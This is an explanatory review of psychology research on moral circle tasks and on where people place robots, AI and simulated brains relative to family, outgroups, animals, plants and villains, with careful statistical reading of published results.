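# Where robots and AI rank relative to animals, plants and human outgroups in moral circle tasks

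## How moral circle tasks work and how a ranking is read from them

The moral circle is the boundary a person draws around the entities they think deserve moral concern. In moral circle tasks, psychologists ask people to sort or rate a list of entities (relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals, trees, landscapes) by how much concern each one deserves. Some researchers have added robots, AI programs and simulated brains to the list to see where people place them relative to the other entities. The results measure people's judgments, and a machine may deserve more or less concern than people give it. The results also depend a good deal on the task, because tasks differ in what they let respondents express.

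The image of the circle comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Expanding The Circle Of Moral Concern* (2016) summarises it as a picture of moral progress in which concern begins with one's own family or tribe and widens over time to larger groups, nations, all humans and perhaps nonhuman animals. Singer's circle had a single edge, so an entity was either worthy of moral consideration or not.

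The first psychological tasks kept that single boundary. *Expanding the moral circle* (Laham, 2009) asked participants either which entities to include in the circle or which to exclude, and the exclusion instruction produced larger circles. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) gives an example of such a checklist, with the instruction to "select those that you feel morally obligated to show concern for". Some later versions include robots and whole brain emulations (simulated brains). Once many people have filled in a checklist, the entities can be ranked by how many people ticked them, and more will tick a baby than a robot. But each person can only mark an entity as in or out, so a tick for a baby counts as much as a tick for a fish.

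### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, designed the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) to measure both the reach and the strength of moral concern. Earlier researchers had either asked yes-or-no questions about many entities or collected graded answers about a few (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018, *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*). The MES collects graded answers about a long list of entities. Respondents first read an explanation of moral circles and then place each entity in one of four rings.

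| Ring | Score | What the respondent accepts by placing an entity there |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | 3 | The highest level of concern, an obligation to ensure the entity's welfare, and a sense of personal responsibility for its treatment |
| Outer circle | 2 | Moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation and responsibility |
| Fringes of moral concern | 1 | Minimal concern, with no obligation and no personal responsibility |
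| Outside the moral boundary | 0 | No concern or standing at all; to feel any would be "extreme or nonsensical" |

Under the scale's wording, respondents already have no obligation to an entity they place on the fringes. Placing it outside, with a score of 0, means that concern for it makes no sense, which is a stronger statement than "this is not my responsibility". An average treats the step from 1 to 0 as the same size as the step from 3 to 2, although the wording doesn't guarantee that.

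The edge of the moral circle can fall in different places on the MES and on a checklist. On the MES, someone who feels minimal concern for a robot but no obligation towards it puts the robot on the fringes of the circle, inside the boundary. On a checklist with the wording that Pauketat quotes, the same person should leave the robot unticked.

The list has 30 entities, three in each of ten categories. In the American version they are:

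- family and friends: a family member, a close friend, a partner or spouse
- ingroup: an American citizen, somebody from the neighbourhood, a co-worker
- outgroup (people seen as belonging to a group other than one's own): a foreign citizen, a member of the opposing political party, somebody with different religious beliefs
- revered people: the US President, a US soldier, a charity worker
- stigmatized people: a homosexual, a mentally challenged individual, a refugee
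- villains: a murderer, a terrorist, a child molester
- high-sentience animals: a chimpanzee, a dolphin, a cow
- low-sentience animals: a chicken, a fish, a bee
- plants: a redwood tree, an apple tree, a rose bush
- environment: a coral reef, an old-growth forest, the Grand Canyon National Park

Eighteen of the scale's thirty entities are human and none is artificial, so a researcher who wants to know where a robot ranks has to add one. The scale's designers tried a category of objects, including rocks, which would have been a useful comparison for machines. They dropped it because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of objects, and because answers were not very consistent across the items in the category. Participants could well have the same difficulty with machines. A respondent who puts a robot outside the moral boundary may have considered its standing and rejected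 it, or may have found the question odd.

Adding up a respondent's 30 scores gives a total from 0 to 90. In the first sample, of 117 Americans, the average total was 44.21. The designers built the scale to compare people with one another, and they showed, for instance, that students with higher totals were more likely to join a letter-writing campaign on behalf of a captive chimpanzee. Averaging each entity's scores across all respondents and putting the averages in order gives a ranking of entities from the same answers. Some results appear by category instead, as a sum over three entities that runs from 0 to 9, and a reader has to divide this sum by three to compare it with a single entity's score.

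The total is a poor guide to where a respondent places any particular entity, and a high total is no evidence that they would include a machine. A respondent can reach 30 points by putting ten entities in the inner circle and excluding the other twenty, or by leaving all thirty on the fringes. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) reports a real case in which effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, expressed less concern for friends and family than a comparison group did, and more for outgroups, villains and animals.

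Crimston and colleagues excluded respondents who scored villains above family or ingroup members, on the grounds that they were not engaging with the task. In the first study, this rule and the attention checks together removed nine of 126 people. The rule is a sensible guard against careless clicking, but it builds a little of the expected order into the data because it also excludes anyone who sincerely held the unusual view.

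Because thirty placements take time, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) cut the list to ten in *Moral expansiveness short form*. The short version, the MESx, keeps the four rings and has one entity from each category: a family member, a citizen of one's country, somebody with different religious beliefs, a charity or aid worker, a mentally challenged individual, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree. To choose them, the researchers gave the full scale to 143 people and picked, from the three entities in each category, the one that best tracked what the three had in common. Totals on the two versions correlated at .984, which the researchers call inflated because the same ten answers count towards both. They do not offer the MESx as a direct replacement for the full scale.

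They also gave the short form twice, five weeks apart, to 307 people. The two sets of totals correlated only moderately, at .61. Some people's circles evidently grew or shrank within weeks, so a published ranking is better understood as a group's average on one occasion than as a stable ranking that each member holds.

### Nested steps and separate ratings

On the MES, a respondent can put any entity in any ring. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) instead used a scale of 16 steps, drawn as circles of growing size. The first nine are human: immediate family, extended family, closest friends, all friends, acquaintances, everyone the respondent has ever met, everyone in their country, everyone on their continent, and everyone on all continents. The other seven are: mammals; mammals plus amphibians, reptiles, fish and birds; all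 animals on earth, including amoebae; all animals in the universe, including alien lifeforms; all living things, including plants; all natural things, including rocks; and "all things in existence".

In one task, respondents see 16 steps, each containing the ones before it, and click the one that marks how far their own moral circle extends. The researchers have fixed the order of entities in advance, so respondents choose only where to stop. The task is nearly useless for ranking machines, because no step names them and only the sixteenth is wide enough to include them. That step also includes gravel, so someone who cares about robots but not gravel cannot express that. Murderers have no step of their own either and are included with everyone else in the country. Pavlović, Azevedo and colleagues (2022) gave the task to 51,404 people from 69 countries in *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral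 responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning*, but even a dataset that large cannot show whether people rank a robot above or below a tree.

A second task, easily confused with the clicking task, uses the same 16 labels. Respondents divide 100 "moral units" among the categories after reading that the categories do not overlap, so units for the extended family exclude the immediate family. This lets a respondent give more units to rocks than to cousins. But because the units are limited, giving more to one category leaves less for the others, a constraint that Waytz and colleagues call artificial. (In a further study with unlimited units, at least one participant handed out 10<sup>53</sup> of them.) Machines still have no category of their own. If the categories do not overlap, machines fall under "all things in existence", with whatever else the other categories leave out, though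 probably few respondents worked this out.

Rating scales use numbers instead of rings. Respondents rate one entity at a time, often from 0 to 100, and the rating for one entity doesn't limit the rating for the next. In a typical item, which Pauketat reproduces from an earlier scale, respondents rate how far they feel morally obligated to show concern for the welfare and interests of people from another country. Ratings can capture fine differences, but a 20 has no agreed meaning, whereas a task with rings includes a sentence explaining what respondents accept when they place an entity on the fringes.

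### What a low average can mean

Suppose that 100 people place two entities, AI and a murderer, in the four rings of the MES. The figures here are invented.

| Invented placements | Outside (0) | Fringes (1) | Outer circle (2) | Inner circle (3) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Murderer | 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0.75 |

The mean for AI is (45 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 100, or 0.65. The mean for the murderer is (15 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 100, or 0.75, so AI ranks last even though 60 people exclude the murderer completely and only 45 exclude AI. The murderer's mean is higher because ten people put him in the inner circle, where nobody puts AI. Those ten may believe that every human being has full moral standing, whatever they have done.

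Summarising the same answers differently can change the ranking. The median response puts AI on the fringes and the murderer outside, so a ranking by medians reverses the order. A checklist that counted any concern would give AI 55 ticks and the murderer 40. A checklist about obligation would count only the outer and inner circles, giving the murderer 25 ticks and AI 10.

"Ranked last", "on the fringes" and "outside the boundary" are different claims that need different evidence, and a mean of 0.65 alone doesn't establish any of them. "Ranked last" compares AI with the other entities on the list, so adding a lower-scoring entity, such as a rock, can make this false. "On the fringes" describes where a typical answer falls on the scale, regardless of how the other entities score. "Outside the boundary" means that people scored AI 0, so supporting this claim requires a count of the people who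 did.

Some published descriptions treat a very low score as total exclusion, as they do with villains. Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, write that adults' moral circles leave villains "cast out altogether", and *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026), a study of Chinese participants, describes murderers as "excluded entirely". The review by Crimston and colleagues is more careful, stating that villains "often lie outside" the circle. In the original American sample, the three villains together averaged a very low 1.10 out of 9, or 0.37 out of 3 each. But total exclusion would give exactly 0, and an average of 0.37 means that at least 12 percent of the placements fell inside some ring.

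The murderer came last of the ten entities on the MESx, with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the mean) of 0.98. Because scores can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, these figures imply that between about 54 and 65 percent of respondents placed him outside the moral circle, so at least a third granted him some concern. Somewhere between 22 and 37 percent must likewise have excluded the apple tree outright, given its standard deviation of 0.90, even though its mean of 1.08 is close to the score for the fringes.

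Low-ranked entities also cluster at the bottom of a four-point scale. A respondent may care slightly more about a murderer than about a robot, and slightly more about a robot than about a rock, but still put all three outside the moral circle because the scale has no ring below that one or between it and the fringes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same person could answer 9, 4 and 0. With so many ties at zero, the order of the last few entities depends on the minority of respondents who did not exclude them, and small gaps between the entities' means are weak evidence for that order. In the invented example, the gap between the murderer and AI is 0.10. If people's answers about the two are unrelated, the standard error of that gap with 100 respondents is about 0.12, so a second hundred people could easily put AI ahead.

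## Circle placements of people, animals, plants and villains

The rank of a robot added to the MES list depends on where people place the other entities. Crimston and colleagues published the first placements in 2016, from 117 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small tasks. For their 2018 study of the short form, they recruited people from the same website, randomly assigned them to the full scale or the ten-entity version, and analysed 518 sets of answers. The table gives all averages on the 0-to-3 scale used for a single entity.

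| Category | 2016, full scale | 2018, full scale | 2018, short form (one entity each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 2.97 | 2.90 | 2.98 (family member) |
| Ingroup | 2.13 | 2.06 | 2.05 (American citizen) |
| Revered people | 1.80 | 1.90 | 2.08 (charity or aid worker) |
| Stigmatized people | 1.78 | 1.79 | 2.21 (mentally challenged individual) |
| Outgroup | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.72 (somebody with different religious beliefs) |
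| High-sentience animals | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.48 (dolphin) |
| Environment | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.41 (old-growth forest) |
| Low-sentience animals | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.28 (fish) |
| Plants | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.08 (apple tree) |
| Villains | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.71 (murderer) |

Every human category except villains ranks above every animal, plant and landscape. In 2016, the categories below the outgroup were, in descending order, high-sentience animals, the environment, low-sentience animals, plants and villains. On average, respondents placed the outgroup (such as a foreign citizen) less than a quarter of a ring above high-sentience animals (such as a chimpanzee), but almost a ring and a half below family and friends (such as a spouse).

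Some of these gaps are too small to rely on. Each person placed all thirty entities, and the standard error of each gap can be calculated from the spreads and correlations that Crimston and colleagues published. In the 2016 sample, high-sentience animals led the environment by only 0.11 (standard error 0.07), and low-sentience animals led plants by only 0.04 (standard error 0.06). Either order could easily be reversed in another sample of 117 people. The gaps are more reliable between plants and villains (0.47, standard error about 0.09), between the environment and low-sentience animals (0.30, standard error about 0.07), and between the outgroup and high-sentience animals (0.22, nearly three times its standard error), with the first of each pair placed higher.

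In 2018 one pair reversed on the full scale, where the environment scored slightly higher than high-sentience animals. On the short form the dolphin still scored slightly higher than the old-growth forest, so the two categories are best treated as tied. Low-sentience animals stayed ahead of plants on both versions, by 0.11 and 0.20, so their lead is probably real, though small.

Factors other than the capacity to feel must also affect this order. In both years, the reef, forest and national park in the environment category scored higher on the full scale than the chicken, the fish and the bee, even though people think such places feel nothing. An old-growth forest also scored higher than an apple tree, although a forest is largely made of trees. People may care about the animals that live in these places, or about the places' age, beauty or rarity.

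### Why plants and villains share the bottom

Research that Crimston and colleagues cite suggests that plants and villains rank low for different reasons. People tend to grant moral rights to entities they credit with experience, such as pain and fear, and to assign moral responsibility to entities they credit with agency, such as self-control and judgment. Plants may rank low because people think they can't suffer. A murderer can suffer, but he is also responsible for what he did, and respondents may withhold concern as a kind of punishment.

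Another possible explanation is that people think villains feel less than others do. Crimston and colleagues raised both explanations and left the question open. They asked 91 Americans how capable each of the thirty entities was of feeling fear and pain, and people who gave higher ratings overall also had somewhat larger moral circles (a correlation of .30). But that result averages over all the entities, so it can't show whether respondents thought the murderer felt little or simply blamed him.

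The correlations between categories suggest that people place villains and plants on separate grounds. In the 2016 sample, respondents' scores for plants were almost unrelated to their scores for villains such as murderers (.02). Respondents who gave villains higher scores also tended to give higher scores to the outgroup, which includes foreigners and political opponents (.42). Scores for plants rose with scores for the environment (.78) and for low-sentience animals (.66).

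*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* found that exceptionally altruistic people had greater concern for outgroups, villains and high-sentience animals, but not for plants or the environment. This was true of both effective altruists and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. The gap between villains and plants, at the bottom of the ranking, was therefore narrower in both groups.

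Villains rank last regardless of how the researchers cleaned their data. Even if the nine people whom Crimston and colleagues removed in 2016 had all put every villain in the inner circle and every plant outside the boundary, villains would still have averaged less than plants (0.55 versus 0.78) and come last. In the 2018 study, the researchers removed only people who had failed an attention check, and villains came last again.

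The evidence on this point is thinner outside the United States. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, gave an adapted MES to 301 people in China (average age 25). Evildoers again fell outside the moral boundary. Respondents who identified more strongly with all of humanity showed more concern for people in the outer circle and on the fringes (correlations of .33 and .38), but not for those outside the boundary. The adapted scale kept only the eighteen human entities, so it can't show whether Chinese respondents would rank a murderer below a tree.

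A machine's rank relative to villains also depends on which villains are used. The murderer alone averaged 0.71 on the short form, while the full villain category averaged 0.46, so a machine averaging 0.6 would rank below the murderer but above the category. These averages came from different people, and respondents may rate a murderer differently when he is the only criminal on the list. A low average also wouldn't show why respondents placed a machine near the bottom. They might think it feels nothing, as with a plant, or hold it responsible for harm, as with a villain.

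### People who put nature before outgroups

An average ranking can hide people who rank in the opposite order. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021) looked for such people in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, a set of three studies with 985 participants that also covered three machines. They called someone a tree-hugger if they gave more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to people from marginalized or stigmatized groups, and a human-lover if they did the reverse. Over a third of participants valued nature above outgroups.

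A minority of this size fits the earlier averages. In the 2016 sample, the outgroup scored slightly higher than high-sentience animals on average, but the gap varied widely between respondents. If such gaps roughly follow a bell curve, about three in ten respondents scored the chimpanzee, dolphin and cow above the three outgroup members, and about one in six scored the three plants above them. These estimates are rough because scores in rings don't follow a bell curve closely, but they show that the size of the minority depends a good deal on whether "nature" means plants or high-sentience animals.

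Rottman and colleagues also found that tree-huggers credited animals with more mental capacity, and members of outgroups with less, than human-lovers did. This fits the idea that people care about whatever they think has a mind, but it doesn't establish which comes first. Someone who already cares little about a group may be slower to credit its members with thoughts and feelings.

Tree-huggers and human-lovers gave the same total amount of concern. Rottman and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people often treat moral concern as a limited supply, so that more for one entity leaves less for another. But equal totals are weak evidence for a limited supply, because sorting people by whether they score nature or outgroups higher tends to produce two groups with similar totals whenever the two scores vary by similar amounts. For example, a person who gives 6 points to nature and 3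 to outgroups has the same total as a person who gives 3 to nature and 6 to outgroups.

In the 2016 sample, outgroup scores rose with scores for high-sentience animals (correlation .36), low-sentience animals (.26) and plants (.21). The correlation with the environment (.15) was also positive, but too weak to distinguish from zero. If moral concern were in limited supply, people who gave more to nature would instead give less to outgroups. Part of the pattern may come from answering habits, because someone who uses the inner rings freely will do so for everything, and that could conceal a modest trade-off.

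Leanings towards people and towards nature were also separate in a task about self-sacrifice. Crimston and colleagues asked 289 Americans to imagine a dictator who would wipe out a group unless a volunteer died in its place, and to say how large the loss would have to be before they volunteered. People with more empathic concern, meaning warm feelings towards those less fortunate, were more willing to die for people from Africa (.33) but no more willing to die for redwood trees (.01). People who felt more connected to nature were slightly more willing to die for coral reefs (.20) and redwoods (.13), but not for people from Africa (−.01).

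Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, looked for the same division in many more countries. They used existing surveys of 7,443 students in 42 samples, and of 640,178 people in 86 nationally representative samples from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. Across the datasets, at least 25 percent of participants valued nature over humans and about 35 percent valued humans over nature, so up to about 40 percent favoured neither.

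The two national surveys are general questionnaires about values and social attitudes. They don't ask anyone to sort entities into rings, so a person whom Law and colleagues count as valuing nature over humans wouldn't necessarily place a forest nearer the centre than a foreigner. The 25 percent figure therefore doesn't directly replicate the "over a third" in the earlier studies, and the difference may be due as much to the questions as to the countries. Still, a large minority favours nature in both the earlier studies and these nationally representative samples.

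Law and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that people value nature at the expense of humans, which is further evidence against the idea that people have a limited supply of moral concern. People who put nature first had stronger pro-environmental attitudes and, to a lesser extent, more bias against outgroups. Putting nature first was more common in countries with better environmental performance and higher human development, but national characteristics explained only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned.

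### The entity, the judge and the pairing

A person's placement of an entity can be broken into parts:

placement = overall average + entity + judge + pairing

The entity part reflects how high people in general place an entity, such as a bee. The judge part reflects how generous a respondent is to everything on the list. The pairing part reflects what the other two don't explain, as when a beekeeper who shows little concern for most things on the list puts the bee in the inner circle. If the entity part were much larger than the other two, one ranking would describe nearly everyone.

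In *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, Jaeger and Wilks (2023) measured how much of the variation in moral concern is explained by the entity, the judge and the pairing of the two. They ran two studies with 836 people from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. All three explained substantial shares, and the pairing explained as much as the entity or the judge did separately. Even if people in general rank dolphins fairly high and a certain respondent is generous, there is still a good deal of uncertainty about where that respondent will put a dolphin. These shares are for all the entities taken together, so the shares for a machine on its own could be quite different.

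The balance also depends on which stretch of the ranking is in question. The averages, spreads and correlations from the 2016 MES sample allow a rough version of the same split, with categories in place of single entities:

| Share of variation in the 2016 sample | Category | Judge | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Outgroup, both animal categories, environment and plants | 12% | 44% | 44% |

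Across the whole list, category explains the most variation in placement, largely because nearly everyone puts family in the inner circle and most people put villains far out. Between the outgroup and plants, category explains only about an eighth of the variation. The rest comes from differences between respondents, what each respondent happens to care about, and chance. These data can't separate the last two because each person placed each entity only once. If a machine lands in this range, many respondents would dispute the order of the entities around it.

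Moral expansiveness seems to vary much less between countries than between individuals. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the full MES to 6,665 people at 41 universities and found that country explained about 4 percent of the variation in total scores. The average total was 45.93, close to the 44.21 of the first American sample. They analysed only totals, though, and people in two countries with the same average total could rank outgroups and animals differently. Their participants were mostly young and came disproportionately from richer countries.

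Saying that a group of American adults ranks a machine below villains is a strong claim, because villains came last by a clear margin in both studies. Saying that they rank it below outgroups is a much weaker claim, because every animal, plant and landscape on the list also ranked below outgroups on average, and a large minority of people placed some part of nature above outgroups. A ranking below plants is between the two in strength. Plants ranked lowest of the natural categories, but only slightly, so a machine just below plants is also not far below a fish.

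Even these averages shift from one sample to another. In the second of the 2016 studies, 119 Americans from the same website had an average total of 54.13, ten points higher than the first sample. That is a third of a ring for each of the thirty entities, more than the 2016 gap between the environment and low-sentience animals. Kirkland and colleagues also point out that the picture of nested circles may lead people to judge each entity relative to the others, in which case a different list could change an entity's score. A machine's average is therefore comparable only with averages from the same people on the same list. For example, an average of 0.95 would put it above plants in the 2016 sample but below them in the 2018 one.

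## Circle placements that include robots and AI

Two research teams have added machines to a graded moral circle task, both in the United States and before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Respondents typically placed machines on the fringes, the ring that scores 1 on the MES. In one study, robots and AI also ranked below an apple tree and a murderer, the two lowest-ranked of the ten entities on the MESx.

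### Robots and AI on a list of twelve

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans through Prolific, a paid research platform. They removed 17 who failed an attention check and analysed the other 283. Respondents had an average age of 34 and leaned left, averaging 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). About 39 percent owned a robot or AI device, but the average respondent came across robots or AI, in person or in the media, only a few times a year.

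At the start, respondents read a definition of robots and AI as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a physical body, that may exist now or in the future. The examples were robots, virtual copies of human brains, and computer programs that solve problems.

In the circle task, participants placed twelve entities in the four MES rings. Ten came from the original scale, one from each category: a family member, a neighbour, someone of a different religion, a charity worker, a refugee, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a chicken, an apple tree and a coral reef. The other two were robots and AI.

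Pauketat and Anthis used the scale to compare people with one another, so their article gives an average total (17.29 out of 36, or 1.44 per entity) but no averages for individual entities or counts of how many people chose each ring. The order comes from *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, where Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) write in their review of earlier research that people placed "artificial intelligence" and "robots" at the fringes, further out than apple trees and murderers. Jacy Reese Anthis is an author of both papers, so the description probably comes from someone who knows the data, but it is a single sentence without numbers. If apple trees and murderers were again the lowest of the other ten entities, AI and robots came last.

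The missing numbers can't be calculated from the average total. The other ten entities would have averaged 1.63 if both machines had averaged 0.5, and 1.53 if both had averaged 1. Both figures for the other ten are plausible, since the first two American samples on the full MES averaged 1.47 and 1.80 per entity.

A gap of less than about 0.16 between the average placements of the machine and the murderer could easily be sampling error. This estimate assumes that placements of the machine vary as widely as placements of the apple tree did on the MESx, and that they are unrelated to placements of the murderer. With 283 people, the standard error of the gap is then about 0.08. Without the two averages, readers can't put much weight on the claim that people care less about AI than about murderers.

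The ranking below apple trees is more certain. On the MESx, the apple tree scored 0.37 above the murderer. If the gap was similar in this sample, a machine that ranked below the murderer was at least that far below the tree, a difference of more than four standard errors.

The circle task also came late in the survey, after respondents had rated their agreement with statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" and how much respect, fear, disgust and other emotions they felt towards AI. Because the researchers randomised the order of the later questions, some respondents had also just considered whether AI should have rights. Someone who had agreed that artificial beings count for less might place a robot further out to be consistent, while someone who guessed that the researchers favour AI rights might place it closer in.

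### Whether people place machines like plants or like villains

Pauketat and Anthis also provide some evidence on whether respondents place machines low for the same reasons as plants or as villains. They ran a factor analysis on 38 questions, including the twelve placements and a range of questions about AI. This statistical method looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together.

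Each question has a loading on each group of questions, or factor, and a loading further from zero means a closer connection. The researchers highlighted loadings of .35 or more. Three of their six factors matter for the placements: "comfortable expansion", "novel expansion" and "practical consideration". The last consists mainly of questions about fairness and rights for AI.

| Entity placed | Comfortable expansion | Novel expansion | Practical consideration |
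|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody of a different religion | .78 | −.05 | −.04 |
| Neighbour | .70 | −.09 | −.06 |
| Charity worker | .70 | −.03 | .01 |
| Refugee | .68 | .00 | .02 |
| Chimpanzee | .57 | .26 | .09 |
| Chicken | .49 | .28 | .02 |
| Murderer | .43 | −.03 | .01 |
| Apple tree | .28 | .46 | −.06 |
| Coral reef | .27 | .29 | .04 |
| AI | .16 | .37 | .39 |
| Robot | .13 | .35 | .37 |
| Family member | .13 | −.11 | .00 |

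Placements of the murderer belong to the same factor as placements of the neighbour and the refugee. People who placed other humans closer to the centre tended to place the murderer closer too. Placements of robots and AI had little connection to that factor. They correlated partly with placements of the apple tree and partly with opinions about fairness and rights for AI.

This is weak evidence that respondents don't treat machines as villains. The machines' loadings only just reach .35, and a person who fears robots needn't be harsh on murderers. Loadings also measure which answers vary together, so machines can load this way and still rank well below the tree. Robots and AI have almost identical loadings, which suggests that respondents hardly distinguished them, so their two low placements are better counted as one finding.

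### On the fringes or outside the boundary

Ladak and colleagues describe the machines as "at the fringes" but further out than the murderer, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier MESx results. The murderer averaged 0.71 in that sample, so anything further out would fall between the fringes (1) and outside the boundary (0). Either the machines averaged less than 0.71 and "at the fringes" is a loose description, or this left-leaning sample was more lenient towards murderers than the earlier one.

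The difference matters because a mean puts only wide limits on how many people excluded machines completely:

| Mean placement of a machine | Smallest possible share choosing "outside" | Largest possible share choosing "outside" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 87% |

The largest shares are possible only if everyone else put the machine in the inner circle, which is unlikely. If nobody put it there, these shares would fall to 50, 65 and 80 percent. Only a mean below 0.5 guarantees that a majority chose 0.

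Researchers also use "exclusion" in different senses. Pauketat and Anthis describe it as "placement away from the center or outside the moral boundary", so a chicken placed on the fringes would count as excluded. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) write in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that people "routinely exclude AIs from the moral circle". In the strict MES sense, this would be true only if many people scored AI 0, which a typical placement on the fringes doesn't establish.

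Other answers from the 2022 study suggest that a sizeable minority did give machines some moral standing. Respondents rated three statements such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too", and the researchers reversed the ratings so that higher scores on the 1 to 7 scale meant more exclusion. The average was 5.00, one point above the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.64. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of respondents leaned towards including AI.

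Pauketat and Anthis also sorted respondents into three clusters by their emotions towards AI and their answers on moral consideration. The most favourable cluster had 63 people, or 22 percent, and the other two had 110 each. The researchers saw a gradient rather than three distinct groups, so the 22 percent depends on the boundaries between clusters.

It is therefore fair to say that machines land "at or beyond the outermost ring," if the outermost ring means the fringes. This isn't very informative, because the apple tree, at 1.08 on the MESx, is also practically on the fringes, and the murderer is beyond them.

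### A supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car

Rottman and colleagues included a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car in their work on tree-huggers and human-lovers. According to Ladak and colleagues, respondents placed all three at the fringes of their moral circles.

This is useful support because it comes from a separate team that used different labels. A self-driving car has little in common with the humanoid robots in films, yet it was placed in the same ring as the intelligent robot. Rottman and colleagues' hypotheses were about nature and human outgroups, so their respondents probably had less reason to think the study was about machines.

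The result confirms that machines fall at the fringes, but not how they rank against other entities there. In the American samples described earlier, plants averaged between 0.84 and 1.08 and low-sentience animals such as fish between 0.88 and 1.28, so a machine at the fringes could rank just above an apple tree, level with it or below it. The description also doesn't show where the three machines ranked relative to murderers, so it can't count as a second finding that machines rank below them.

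### Simulated brains

Checklists could show how many people include a machine at all. Pauketat cites a 2021 study by Ladak and colleagues on whole brain emulations as an example of the method, but that study used a graded rating, so it doesn't give the percentage of people who included an emulation.

In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis asked 273 Americans to rate, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a great deal), how much moral concern they should show emulations, which are software models of human brains. Respondents first read about a future in which engineers build these models from brain scans. They then read an article about an emulation created to work in a factory, where it endured unpleasant conditions and suffered psychologically before being shut down as obsolete.

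A parallel experiment with 271 other people used an article about a farmed pig. In both experiments, the researchers told some people to imagine how the individual felt, told others to stay objective, and gave the rest no instruction.

| Instruction | Average concern for emulations | Average concern for farmed pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine its feelings | 3.95 | 5.12 |
| No instruction | 4.05 | 4.72 |
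| Stay objective | 4.04 | 4.93 |

The instructions made no reliable difference to concern, so the groups can be pooled. In the pooled data, emulations rank below pigs, averaging 4.01 compared with 4.92 for pigs, a gap of about six standard errors. The average for emulations is at the midpoint of the scale.

The story probably explains part of this, because respondents had just read about an emulation's suffering, whereas participants in the circle tasks saw little more than a label. An emulation is also a copy of a human mind, so people may extend to it some of their concern for humans. Respondents disagreed widely, with standard deviations between 1.80 and 1.95.

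The same respondents rated rocks, trees, dogs, farmed pigs, other people and family. The researchers averaged these six ratings into a single measure of general concern, so the results don't show where artificial entities rank among them. They later published the work as *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (2023).

### Old data, young samples and broad labels

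No study from 2023 to 2026 seems to have included robots, chatbots or AI in a task like the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES). Researchers have kept using the scale, but Kirkland and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used lists that don't include machines. Pauketat and colleagues still describe research on the moral consideration of AI as "relatively sparse".

The existing placements therefore date from before many people began talking to AI regularly. More contact could move machines inward. In the 2022 study, people who encountered AI more often were less inclined to exclude it from considerations of fairness, though they may have sought it out because they already liked it. Familiarity can also make people hostile, and Pauketat and colleagues mention the viral use of "clankers" as a slur for robots and AI.

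The 2022 sample probably rated machines more favorably than American adults as a whole would. Of the 283 respondents, 212 were 41 or younger, and the younger generations excluded AI less. Average exclusion was 4.85 for Generation Z and 4.78 for millennials, compared with 5.52 for Generation X and 5.68 for baby boomers. An older and more conservative sample might place machines even further out, but it might also place murderers further out, so either could rank lower.

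Placements are also hard to interpret when a label is as broad as "robots". One respondent may picture a vacuum cleaner and another a simulated human brain, since the survey's definition covered both, along with present and future machines. When Pauketat and Anthis asked whether AI's feelings are worth the same as human feelings, the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 was 1.92 for current AI and 3.15 for future AI. They chose a broad label to study AI as a social group, but a single placement then averages over whatever people imagined.

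Neither description of the circle results compares machines with an inert object, so last place on a list of people, animals, plants and landscapes could mean that respondents see machines as mere objects or as something slightly more. In a 2025 study by Ladak and colleagues, respondents rated moral patiency (the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly) from 0 to 100, and all 14 AI systems scored above a rock and below an ant. If the MES list included a rock, it might well rank below the machines.

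## Ratings of machines, animals and objects on one scale

Psychologists had people compare a robot with humans and animals long before the circle studies of 2021 and 2022. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, two at a time. Seven were living humans: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot named Kismet. Each survey asked one question about all 78 possible pairs, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

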